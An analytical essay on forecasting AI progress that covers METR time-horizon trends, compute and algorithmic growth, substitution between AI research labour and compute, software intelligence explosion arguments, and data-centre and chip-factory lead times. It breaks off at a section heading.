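| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, updated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, so it confirms a faster trend that dates from around 2024, not a new acceleration. The exact rate also depends on which tasks METR chooses. In the table, the updated set of tasks gives noticeably faster growth than the earlier set, though both cover mostly the same AI models.

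In the model, faster growth in compute could explain the 1.9-fold increase in the time horizon's growth rate only if research compute also grew 1.9 times as fast. If compute used to grow fourfold a year, it would now have to grow about fifteenfold. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and time horizons had historically grown at nearly the same rate, which gives a lower requirement of about tenfold a year.

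Compute has not grown nearly that fast. OpenAI reports that its compute, measured by electrical power draw, roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. Epoch AI accounts for newer chips doing more work per watt, but still estimates only about fourfold growth a year. Anthropic's compute spending has also grown about fourfold a year. Davidson (2026) also says in *Updates from METR report* that compute growth has not accelerated, though he gives no data.

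So something else must have changed. Under the model's equation, either each doubling of effective compute now adds more to the time horizon, or algorithms are improving faster than growth in experimental compute can explain.

#### More time horizon from the same effective compute

Part of the change may come from the measuring scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI models than 2-minute ones, but that above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with task length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

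The best models crossed this easy stretch after 2023. On the updated tasks, GPT-4, from 2023, has a time horizon of less than four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, has one of about an hour. Some of the fast growth in those years was therefore probably an effect of the scale. The scale cannot explain the later growth, which was all above the easy stretch. The time horizon rose from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is about 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one roughly every four months. This comparison is rough because the 27-hour figure comes from newer tasks.

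Errors in the human times do not seem to explain the speed-up either. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons themselves 2.3 times too high or too low. The available data also could not rule out that METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that could distort the doubling time as well.

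A more substantial explanation is reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score, and Davidson attributes some of the recent speed-up to it. Practice on long tasks that a computer can score should help most on tests made of such tasks, so developers may now get a longer time horizon from the same effective compute. Some of that gain could be temporary, because a developer that starts with very little reinforcement learning can increase the compute used for it many times faster than its total compute, but only until it takes up a large share of the total.

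#### Faster algorithmic progress

AI systems may also be doing enough research to speed up the search for better algorithms. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, summarises its findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Several things may have started the speed-up, but AI automation is probably by far the main reason the faster pace has continued.

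METR's estimate of the speed-up is uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasons for thinking that automation was the main cause.

METR's two measurements also put the acceleration at different times. Time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, while the assessment of Anthropic found that the pace of progress had doubled compared with a period that ran until October 2025. The assessment used a version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores instead of time horizons, and it included models Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone would fit a single jump followed by growth at the old rate.

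The simplest explanation is that reinforcement learning and the measuring scale account for much of the early speed-up, and that AI research labour has contributed more recently. If AI labour matters this much, the assumption that only compute constrains algorithms no longer holds. But compute still matters. If its effect is the same as before 2025, it provides 1.7 of the current 3.3 doublings a year, or about half.

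### Multiplying spending, hardware and algorithms

A simpler approach is to multiply the sources of effective compute. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use three yearly growth factors:

1.5 (compute per dollar) × 2.5 (spending on hardware) × 3 (algorithms) ≈ 11

They round this down to tenfold a year, which would multiply effective compute by 1,000 in three years and by 10 billion in ten.

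The spending factor is an average over the past decade. Using the more recent rates from the previous section, 1.7 for hyperscaler capex and 1.3 for chips, raises the result to between six- and sevenfold. This higher estimate fits frontier developers better, because the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year.

The factor for algorithms is the least certain. Genewein and colleagues use threefold a year, based on older studies of image recognition and language models, and also cite a newer estimate of sixfold. Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5-fold a year from METR's data, by calculating how fast algorithms must have improved to account for the growth in time horizons that compute doesn't explain. Their method has the advantage of including improvements that developers make after the initial training, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a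 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

Effective compute is also not a measure of capability, which Genewein and colleagues say could grow linearly or exponentially as effective compute rises. With the γ of 0.45 measured on the Llama and Qwen model families from 2024, elevenfold annual growth in effective compute doubles the time horizon every seven or eight months, about the old rate. To double it every 3.6 months, effective compute would have to grow about 160-fold a year. If training compute supplied a factor of four, algorithms would have to supply a factor of 40, which is above even the top of that very wide interval. This is a good reason to think that γ is higher for the newest models.

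The multiplication also treats the three factors as independent, so if spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 a year. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress would also slow, because researchers would have less additional compute for experiments. The two approaches give similar results for the past, when all three factors were growing, but different predictions for what happens when compute growth falls.

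### Whether better algorithms depend on scale

Scale could matter for algorithms in another way, because some new methods save much more compute in large models than in small ones. A developer that trained only small models would get little benefit from them.

A well-known estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues is that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. Even after including improvements from other studies, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

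They also found that the gains overlap. Multiplying the savings from the individual changes predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older kind of model, but combining the changes gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. Estimating algorithmic progress by multiplying the gains from separate discoveries therefore tends to overstate it.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Before 2017, leading language models were often LSTMs, which process text one step at a time. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process many words in parallel. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the models improved, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. A later change in how developers balance model size against training data also saved more compute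 in larger models. By their estimate, these two changes provided 88% of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

If that is right, growing compute caused part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress. Developers adopted the transformer once and then got more out of it each year because their models kept getting larger. If compute had grown more slowly, measured algorithmic progress would have been slower too, even if researchers had made the same discoveries. This supports Whitfill and colleagues' conclusion that algorithmic gains depend on compute, but the mechanism is different. In their equations, compute matters because researchers need it for experiments.

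It also exposes a weakness in the first equation, Y = F(A × C), in which an algorithmic improvement multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. This is not true of the change from LSTMs to transformers. The test on Llama and Qwen would not have detected the problem because both are families of transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues found that old and new transformers benefit almost equally from scale.

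The biggest model they trained had 29 million adjustable values, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model of 2023, so the 88% figure depends on a very long extrapolation. The experiments also cover only initial training up to 2023, and much recent progress has come from later stages of training. Genewein and colleagues read the literature differently and attribute most algorithmic progress to many small improvements.

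Davidson still regarded the issue as unsettled in November 2026. In his view, METR's finding that it could foresee no bottlenecks at Anthropic is only weak evidence against a strong dependence on scale. Anthropic's compute was growing quickly throughout that period, so METR could not observe what happens to algorithmic progress when compute stops growing.

### From 27 hours to a month

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Going from 27 hours to 167 is a 6.2-fold increase, or about 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take a little over nine months.

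If research compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, its exponential growth rate would halve. How much this would slow AI development depends on how much of the current pace comes from compute.

| Assumption | Time to reach one-month tasks |
|---|---|
| Compute growth does not fall | 9 months |
| Compute drives all progress, as in the main model | 19 months |
| Human researchers also contribute, as in the extended model | 17 months |
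| Algorithms keep improving threefold a year regardless | 13 months |
| Compute drives only the old seven-month trend, and the extra speed continues without it | 13 months |

In the fourth row, effective compute grows sixfold a year instead of twelvefold, so its growth rate falls by 28% instead of by half. In the last row, the slowdown halves the 1.7 doublings a year that the old trend provided and does not change the other 1.6 doublings.

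The last row fits the recent evidence best, but its assumption that the extra speed is entirely independent of compute is probably too optimistic. Reinforcement learning and AI systems that do research both need compute. A delay between four and ten months therefore seems reasonable. All these figures also assume that the slowdown takes effect at once. Developers would still be using chips they had already received, so the actual delay to a milestone this close would probably be smaller.

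The starting point is at least as uncertain as the effect of compute. If METR's time horizons are 2.3 times too high or too low, the date moves by more than four months. The gap between tests and real work could be much larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI for research. At 80% reliability, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If a 33-fold gap stayed constant, AI would be able to do real research tasks of a given length about 18 months after it could do METR's tasks of that length. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure is also growing more slowly, so the delay could be longer.

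### What one more project adds

A single project raises compute once, whereas the slowdown above changes its annual growth rate. In the model, a developer that doubles its research compute once and then returns to its old growth rate ends up with a time horizon about 1.85 times as long as it would otherwise have had. At the current pace, that puts it about three months ahead of where it would have been, compared with about six months at the old seven-month pace. The lead stays constant after that.

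The same method can be applied to a $50 billion data centre project, which buys roughly 1.2 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The trend in the previous section implies that the world will have about 49 million at the end of 2026, so the project would add about 3%. If that compute were spread across the industry in the usual proportions, it would bring progress forward by about four days at the current pace and eight days at the old one.

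The effect is much larger if a single developer gets all the chips. An extra 1.5 million H100-equivalents would bring forward the progress of a developer that already has 5 million by about five weeks at the current pace, assuming it keeps its usual split of compute between research and customers. The frontier would advance by the same amount if that developer was already in the lead, but if it was several months behind, the extra chips would mostly help it catch up.

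## Judging whether research labour can replace compute

The calculation for one more data centre was based on the assumption that research compute determines how fast a developer finds better algorithms. But AI systems now do some of the research, so a developer could also speed up by running more AI researchers on the chips it already has. New chips will matter less than the calculation implies if these researchers' ideas can make up for running fewer experiments, but more if every good idea still needs a large test run, because there will be far more ideas to test.

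Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily research labour can replace compute. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a developer that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. If σ is zero, the developer needs the two in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs one driver for each car on the road. If σ is high, it can easily replace one with the other. Compute and labour are called complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

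### Ten times the labour on the same chips

A common formula combines compute K and labour L into a single research input R:

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The halves are weights, set equal to keep the arithmetic simple. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = √(K × L). In the table, K and L both start at 1, then labour increases while compute stays at 1.

| σ | R with 10 times the labour | R with 100 times the labour | Highest possible R |
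|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

At σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to R = 1/(½/K + ½/L). Ten times the labour shrinks the second term from 0.5 to 0.05, so R is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Infinite labour would remove that term, and R would reach only 2.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms alone cut the compute needed for a given score on graduate-level science questions by a factor of 3.2 a year. At that rate, the same chips could run ten times as many AI researchers of equal ability after two years.

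R replaces experimental compute in the earlier equation for algorithms, so a higher R speeds up algorithmic progress at first. Ideas then get harder to find, so the pace of progress does not permanently rise by the same factor as R.

### An estimate from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they collected or estimated headcount, pay, the rental price of compute and the compute used for research, giving 27 observations. They measured how compute per employee changed as pay rose relative to the price of compute. This follows the definition of σ directly, provided the companies were minimising their costs and AI did little of the research before 2025.

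The result was σ = 2.58. At that value, a company uses six times as much compute per employee when pay doubles relative to the price of compute, so labour and compute are strong substitutes.

But frontier models grew enormously over those years, and testing whether an idea works on a frontier model may require an experiment of nearly that size. So Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which the inputs are labour and the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, measured as its research compute divided by its training compute. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would make labour and experiments almost perfect complements.

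The answers differ because a FLOP became much cheaper while a frontier experiment became more expensive. For example, if the price of a FLOP halves and the largest training run grows tenfold, an experiment of that size costs five times as much. Meanwhile, the companies were putting a growing share of their budgets into compute. If raw compute is the input, that share grew as the price fell, which happens when buyers can use the cheaper input to replace another. If the input is frontier experiments, the price rose too, and buyers spend a larger share on a more expensive input when they cannot manage without it.

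Neither number is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had a research compute figure for only one company in one year, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, although that number is supposed to be one of the two inputs. It also puts nearly the same quantity on both sides of the frontier-experiments regression, so the regression's excellent fit (R² = 0.98) is weak evidence that it is right.

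The finding that compute and labour are substitutes is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, σ was 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67. Neither estimate is clearly different from 1.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls these findings inconclusive and lists no other direct estimate. Other figures measure other kinds of substitution. Tadepalli uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, for substitution between research tasks, but takes it from a model of the wider economy. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers a value of at least 0.5 from Anthropic's code output, but for substitution between coding and the rest of a researcher's work.

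### The case for a software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion, also called a software-only singularity, is a scenario in which AI progress keeps accelerating without additional chips or human researchers. AI systems find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more AI researchers with greater ability, and these find further improvements. Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, are the best-known proponents of the idea that this could happen.

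Whether the loop accelerates depends on σ and on λ/β, the ratio from the algorithms equation that compares the benefit of more research with the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for a company whose AI can fully replace its human researchers:

- If σ is above 1, λ/β must be above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, λ/β must be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

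Tadepalli reports that published central estimates of λ/β range from about 0.8 to 4, and puts the value at 1.07. At 1.07, each doubling of research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to keep the loop going. On that estimate, an explosion is about as likely as not if labour and compute are substitutes, but the estimate falls well short of what an explosion requires if σ is 1. Tadepalli's simulation produces an explosion in 49% of draws, but it leaves out experimental compute, so it does not test whether a shortage of experiments would stop one.

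Davidson replies to the compute objection that software progress could accelerate hugely even if research labour and compute are complements. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the case of ρ = −0.2, or an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.83. Unlimited AI labour would then raise the pace of software progress about 30-fold before compute prevented any further increase. At that pace, ten years of software progress would take four months. The reply depends heavily on the value of σ, though, since the same calculation gives only a twofold increase at σ = 0.5.

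More thought can also replace some experiments. Researchers can design experiments better, choose more carefully which ones to run, and use small tests to predict the results of large ones. If a developer can learn what it needs from a test with a thousandth of the compute, it can run a thousand small tests with the compute it would have used for one large one. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of that kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. They would change only if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating from small tests.

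Some evidence suggests that AI is improving at choosing what to try. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next research step with a human researcher's, Claude's was better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from about half for the models released in 2025. The comparison used difficult moments in real research sessions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, so the percentage may not hold for ordinary decisions. The experiment also did not measure whether better choices saved compute.

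### The case that large experiments set the pace

Sceptics answer that researchers eventually have to test ideas at scale. The best example is the transformer, whose advantage grows with model size, so small experiments would have understated it. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this argument in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more compute, no matter how many AI researchers are working on them.

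Proponents can reasonably reply that researchers may have found so many methods that work best at large scale because compute was growing, which made those methods worth finding. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work without extra scale.

AI systems that do research also need chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and that a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A chip that runs an agent cannot run an experiment at the same time, so AI labour takes compute from the experiments it is supposed to replace. More efficient models ease this problem,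 perhaps by a factor of three a year if the estimate for science questions also holds for research.

AI may help with only some parts of research. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on chips. If that code already runs at 50% of maximum efficiency, even a perfect AI programmer can only double its efficiency. Progress would then speed up for a while and slow down once the parts that AI cannot improve hold it back.

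Even a successful software explosion could leave a large role for capital spending. In Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, as The Decoder describes it, compute is the only limit on the pace of development. A company in that position would have strong reasons to buy more chips.

### How much research AI does now

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and had its own models rate how far AI had automated it. The company published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings.

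The increase is striking even if the level is far off, but the share of tasks Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work overall would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people spend time supervising it.

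The figures on code are an even less direct measure of progress. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to The State of AI, and more than 90% in September, according to the company's stock-market filing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that each contributor was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024.

Kwa estimates what writing eight times as much code means for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, their output is multiplied by about √8, or 2.8. Kwa then borrows a formula for the speed of research and development, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, in which 2.8 times the labour makes research and development about 1.8 times as fast. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. AI tends to write longer code for the same job, and people now ask for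 programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. Adjusting for longer code and for AI helping less with the most important code lowers the 2.8 to about 2.

Kwa's formula assumes an elasticity (σ) of 1. With the same weights, 2.8 times the labour gives a speed-up of about 1.6 at σ = 0.5 and 1.9 at σ = 2. These values are so close that we cannot estimate the elasticity from speed-ups of the current size, given how roughly they are measured.

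Guesses about larger speed-ups vary far more. Anthropic has estimated that doubling its overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it observed, which would mean roughly a 40-fold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that doubling progress would take about a fivefold gain, and interprets another group's forecasting model as implying about eightfold. If progress rose in proportion to R with equal weights, a 40-fold requirement would imply a σ of about 0.5, an eightfold requirement 0.6 and a fivefold requirement 0.7. A modest disagreement about σ can therefore produce an eightfold disagreement about how much more productive researchers must become.

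METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closest to measuring the pace of AI development. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Most of the gain comes from AI helping human researchers, as Globaia notes in its summary, and AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

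This finding allows a rough check on σ. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace 1.8-fold. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms provided about 46% of past growth in time horizons. If the rest grew as before, algorithmic progress must have become about 2.7 times as fast, which is more than the maximum of 2 at σ = 0.5. This is only weak evidence against strong complementarity, because METR's estimate of the acceleration falls from about 2 to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Algorithmic progress would then need to be only 1.7 times as fast, which is below the maximum.

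Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They calculate that it would be if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI, and Claude had improved by 16 points since February 2025, so the gain was about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but that the gain per point is rising.

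Better measurements will be hard to get. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20% longer to finish tasks with AI, but believed it had made them faster. METR started a larger trial that August, but many programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR (2026) concluded that the results were unreliable. Surveys of staff are easier to run, but the first trial is a good reason to discount them, because the programmers in it misjudged how AI affected their own speed.

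### Forecasting without knowing the elasticity

A forecaster should report two results, one treating research labour and compute as complements and one treating them as substitutes. The table shows the research input of a developer with ten times the research labour it would have had without AI, at three levels of compute. A value of 1 is the research input from ordinary labour with compute on trend.

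| Research compute | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of trend | 0.95 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| On trend | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Twice the trend | 3.3 | 4.5 | 5.2 |

At σ = 0.5, losing half the compute cancels the gain from ten times the labour. At σ = 2, the same loss reduces the developer's research input by about 14%. A forecast of how much a cut in capital spending would slow AI therefore depends heavily on σ.

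The value of σ matters much less while AI labour is scarce. With no extra labour, doubling compute raises research input by 33% at σ = 0.5 and by 46% at σ = 2. With ten times the labour, it raises research input by 83% at σ = 0.5 and by 21% at σ = 2. Forecasters can therefore almost ignore σ for the next few months if AI's contribution stays modest, but it could dominate a forecast for 2028.

If algorithms provide 46% of progress and training compute stays on trend, ten times the research labour would initially raise the overall pace of progress by a factor of 1.4 at σ = 0.5 and 2.5 at σ = 2. The doubling time for time horizons would then fall from the old seven months to five months in the first case and just under three in the second. The forecast should give both numbers, since an average would describe neither case.

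Developers could narrow the range with little effort. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If doubling the researchers would help almost as much as doubling both, labour can substitute for much of the compute. If managers would gain little from doubling either one alone, the forecaster should give more weight to the low-elasticity case.

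## Allowing for construction times and shortages

Forecasting AI progress in 2028 requires knowing how much compute will be running by then. Money that a company commits today adds to that compute only after a lead time, the gap between deciding to invest in capacity and using it. The lead time is close to zero for rented chips and about five years for a new chip factory.

### From a decision to working chips

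Edelman and Ho estimated typical lead times in a September 2025 essay for Epoch AI. The last column applies their estimates to a decision made in December 2026.

| What the lab needs | Lab's investment in compute | Lead time | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none | at once |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year | mid-2027 |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years | late 2027 to late 2028 |
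| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | late 2028 to late 2029 |
| More equipment in existing chip factories | $30 billion | 2 years | late 2028 |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years | late 2030 to late 2031 |

The dollar figures show roughly how much a single lab has to invest in compute before each limit starts to matter. A lab that invested $300 billion might need tens or hundreds of millions of chips, more than existing factories could make, so someone would have to build new ones.

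A yearly capex budget covers items with different lead times. Servers and networking equipment can be running within months if a building is ready for them, but a new data centre usually takes a year or two to build. A rise in server spending is therefore a better guide to compute in the coming year than a rise in construction spending, which is a better guide to the year after that.

Developers then need more months to train a model on the new chips and release it. If a company decides in December 2026 to build on an empty field, the chips it installs there will probably not contribute to any model released before 2028.

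### How the delays add up

Edelman and Ho used these lead times to argue that growth in compute would soon slow. They started with OpenAI, which had roughly $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and assumed that this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year:

15 × 2.2^5.3 ≈ 1,000

On that trend, OpenAI would have $1 trillion worth of compute after 5.3 years, near the end of 2030. If every tenfold increase in the stock of compute adds a year to lead times, growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion (1.8 tenfold increases) would make lead times 1.8 years longer. That by itself would move the date only to 2032.

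Their own date is around 2035, because they expect investors to grow the stock in steps and see what each step earns before paying for the next. (When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion at once in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.) A longer lead time early on therefore delays every later step.

Treating each 2.2-fold increase as one step reproduces the result. The first step takes a year, and each later step takes about four months longer than the one before, because 2.2-fold growth is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. The total delay after n steps is about 0.17 × n² years.

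| Stock of compute | Date on trend | Date with longer lead times | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | mid-2026 | autumn 2026 | 2 months |
| $73 billion | mid-2027 | early 2028 | 8 months |
| $160 billion | mid-2028 | early 2030 | 1.5 years |
| $350 billion | mid-2029 | spring 2032 | 2.7 years |
| $770 billion | mid-2030 | autumn 2034 | 4.3 years |
| $1 trillion | late 2030 | late 2035 | 4.9 years |

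The inputs are rough. The 2.2 comes from just two figures, compute spending of about $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. The essay's main calculation assumes that lead times grow by a year per tenfold increase, but a later passage treats eight months as the central estimate and four months as plausible. Eight months would give a total delay of 3.2 years, and four months would give 1.6.

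The assumption that investors wait matters even more. If companies order the next round of capacity before they know how the last one did, the steps overlap and the delay shrinks toward 1.8 years. Many companies already do this. Alphabet has signed hundreds of billions of dollars of supply agreements that run to about 2030, and Anthropic has promised Microsoft at least $44.9 billion by May 2033 whether or not it uses the capacity (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

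Edelman and Ho raise a version of this objection. Better benchmarks, or scaling laws for economic value, might let investors predict returns without waiting for a finished product. Lead times might also shrink. Builders can apply for permits before funding arrives, a government could pay for a crash programme, and robots or AI systems might eventually speed up design and construction, though Edelman and Ho call this last idea very speculative. Their best example of fast construction is Colossus 1, which xAI built in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes one to two years. They still conclude that lead times would grow enough to cause a slowdown.

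Even if they are right, growth in the largest training runs would not slow immediately. A lab can move compute from other uses into training, and Edelman and Ho thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two.

### What has happened since the forecast

The forecast implies a delay of only two months by mid-2026, so it is too early to reject it. But there is little sign of a slowdown so far. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year instead of 2.2-fold, although part of that reflects higher rental prices. Worldwide, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is well below the roughly sixfold growth of 2023, but the drop came before the forecast. Hints of a further slowdown since then are not statistically significant, and they may only reflect a lull before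 Nvidia starts selling its next generation of chips, called Rubin.

Individual data centres have grown faster still. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. Only ten sites or expansions set records in that period, and when Epoch AI allowed for errors in the data, the estimate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

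Growth looks slower over the next year. xAI's Colossus 2 reached about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, and Epoch AI expects no meaningfully larger site until the second half of 2027. It then projects a return to the trend, with 3.5 million H100-equivalents at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in November 2027 and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in January 2028. Growth from Colossus 2 to Hyperion would average about 2.2-fold a year. If those two projects are delayed, the case for a slowdown will look much stronger.

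Hyperion, by contrast, is now projected for January 2028, about three years after the project began. In 2025 Edelman and Ho expected it in late 2029 or 2030, which would have been four to five years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, so the estimate of two to three years for a very large data centre was probably a little too long.

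The two Colossus sites give some support to the idea that bigger projects take longer. xAI built Colossus 1, which opened with 100,000 H100s, in four months. Colossus 2 took about 16 months to reach eleven times that capacity, counting from February 2025, when Epoch AI's record of the site begins. The extra year is almost exactly what Edelman and Ho assumed for a tenfold increase. But Colossus 2 was running 280,000 H100-equivalents within eight months. Builders open large sites in stages, so owners can use part of the capacity and find out what it earns long before the site is finished.

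Microsoft cut its 2026 capital spending guidance by $5 billion because some of its contracts for outside GPU capacity slipped into the first half of 2027, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界 in *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026). Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply, so the company postponed the spending rather than cancelling it. If the whole $5 billion was for AI capacity at the typical cost per gigawatt, about 130,000 H100-equivalents will arrive some months late, which is less than half a percent of what the world will probably add in 2026.

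Other companies that rent out AI chips are also running late. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) notes that one of them, IREN, moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualised revenue into 2027, and that Microsoft is reviewing its relationships with specialist AI cloud suppliers.

### Chip factories

Epoch AI concluded in August 2026, from a study of Anthropic's expansion, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute. A chip shortage is a more likely obstacle. Hyperscalers can order as many chips as they like, but the manufacturers decide how much to expand. The most important manufacturer is TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips.

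When TSMC adds equipment to an existing factory, much of it comes from the Dutch company ASML and takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. TSMC then has to install it and raise the share of chips that work. Edelman and Ho estimate that the whole process takes about two years. TSMC's expansion budget for 2026 therefore mostly affects how many chips it can make in 2028, and its output in 2027 depends largely on what it spent in 2025. A hyperscaler that raises its 2027 budget today can outbid other buyers for that output, but the industry as a whole will get few extra chips that year, and some of the money will go to higher prices.

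New factories take longer. Edelman and Ho estimated construction times of about three years for TSMC's plant in Arizona and about two and a half years on average for American chip factories between 2010 and 2020. Permits add more time. Federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average in the 2010s, although Edelman and Ho expected them to be less of an obstacle under the current government.

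Better designs let factories deliver more computing power without making many more chips. Nvidia's B200 has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, because the newer chips are more powerful. So the supply of compute can still jump within a few months when a new chip arrives.

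#### Terafab

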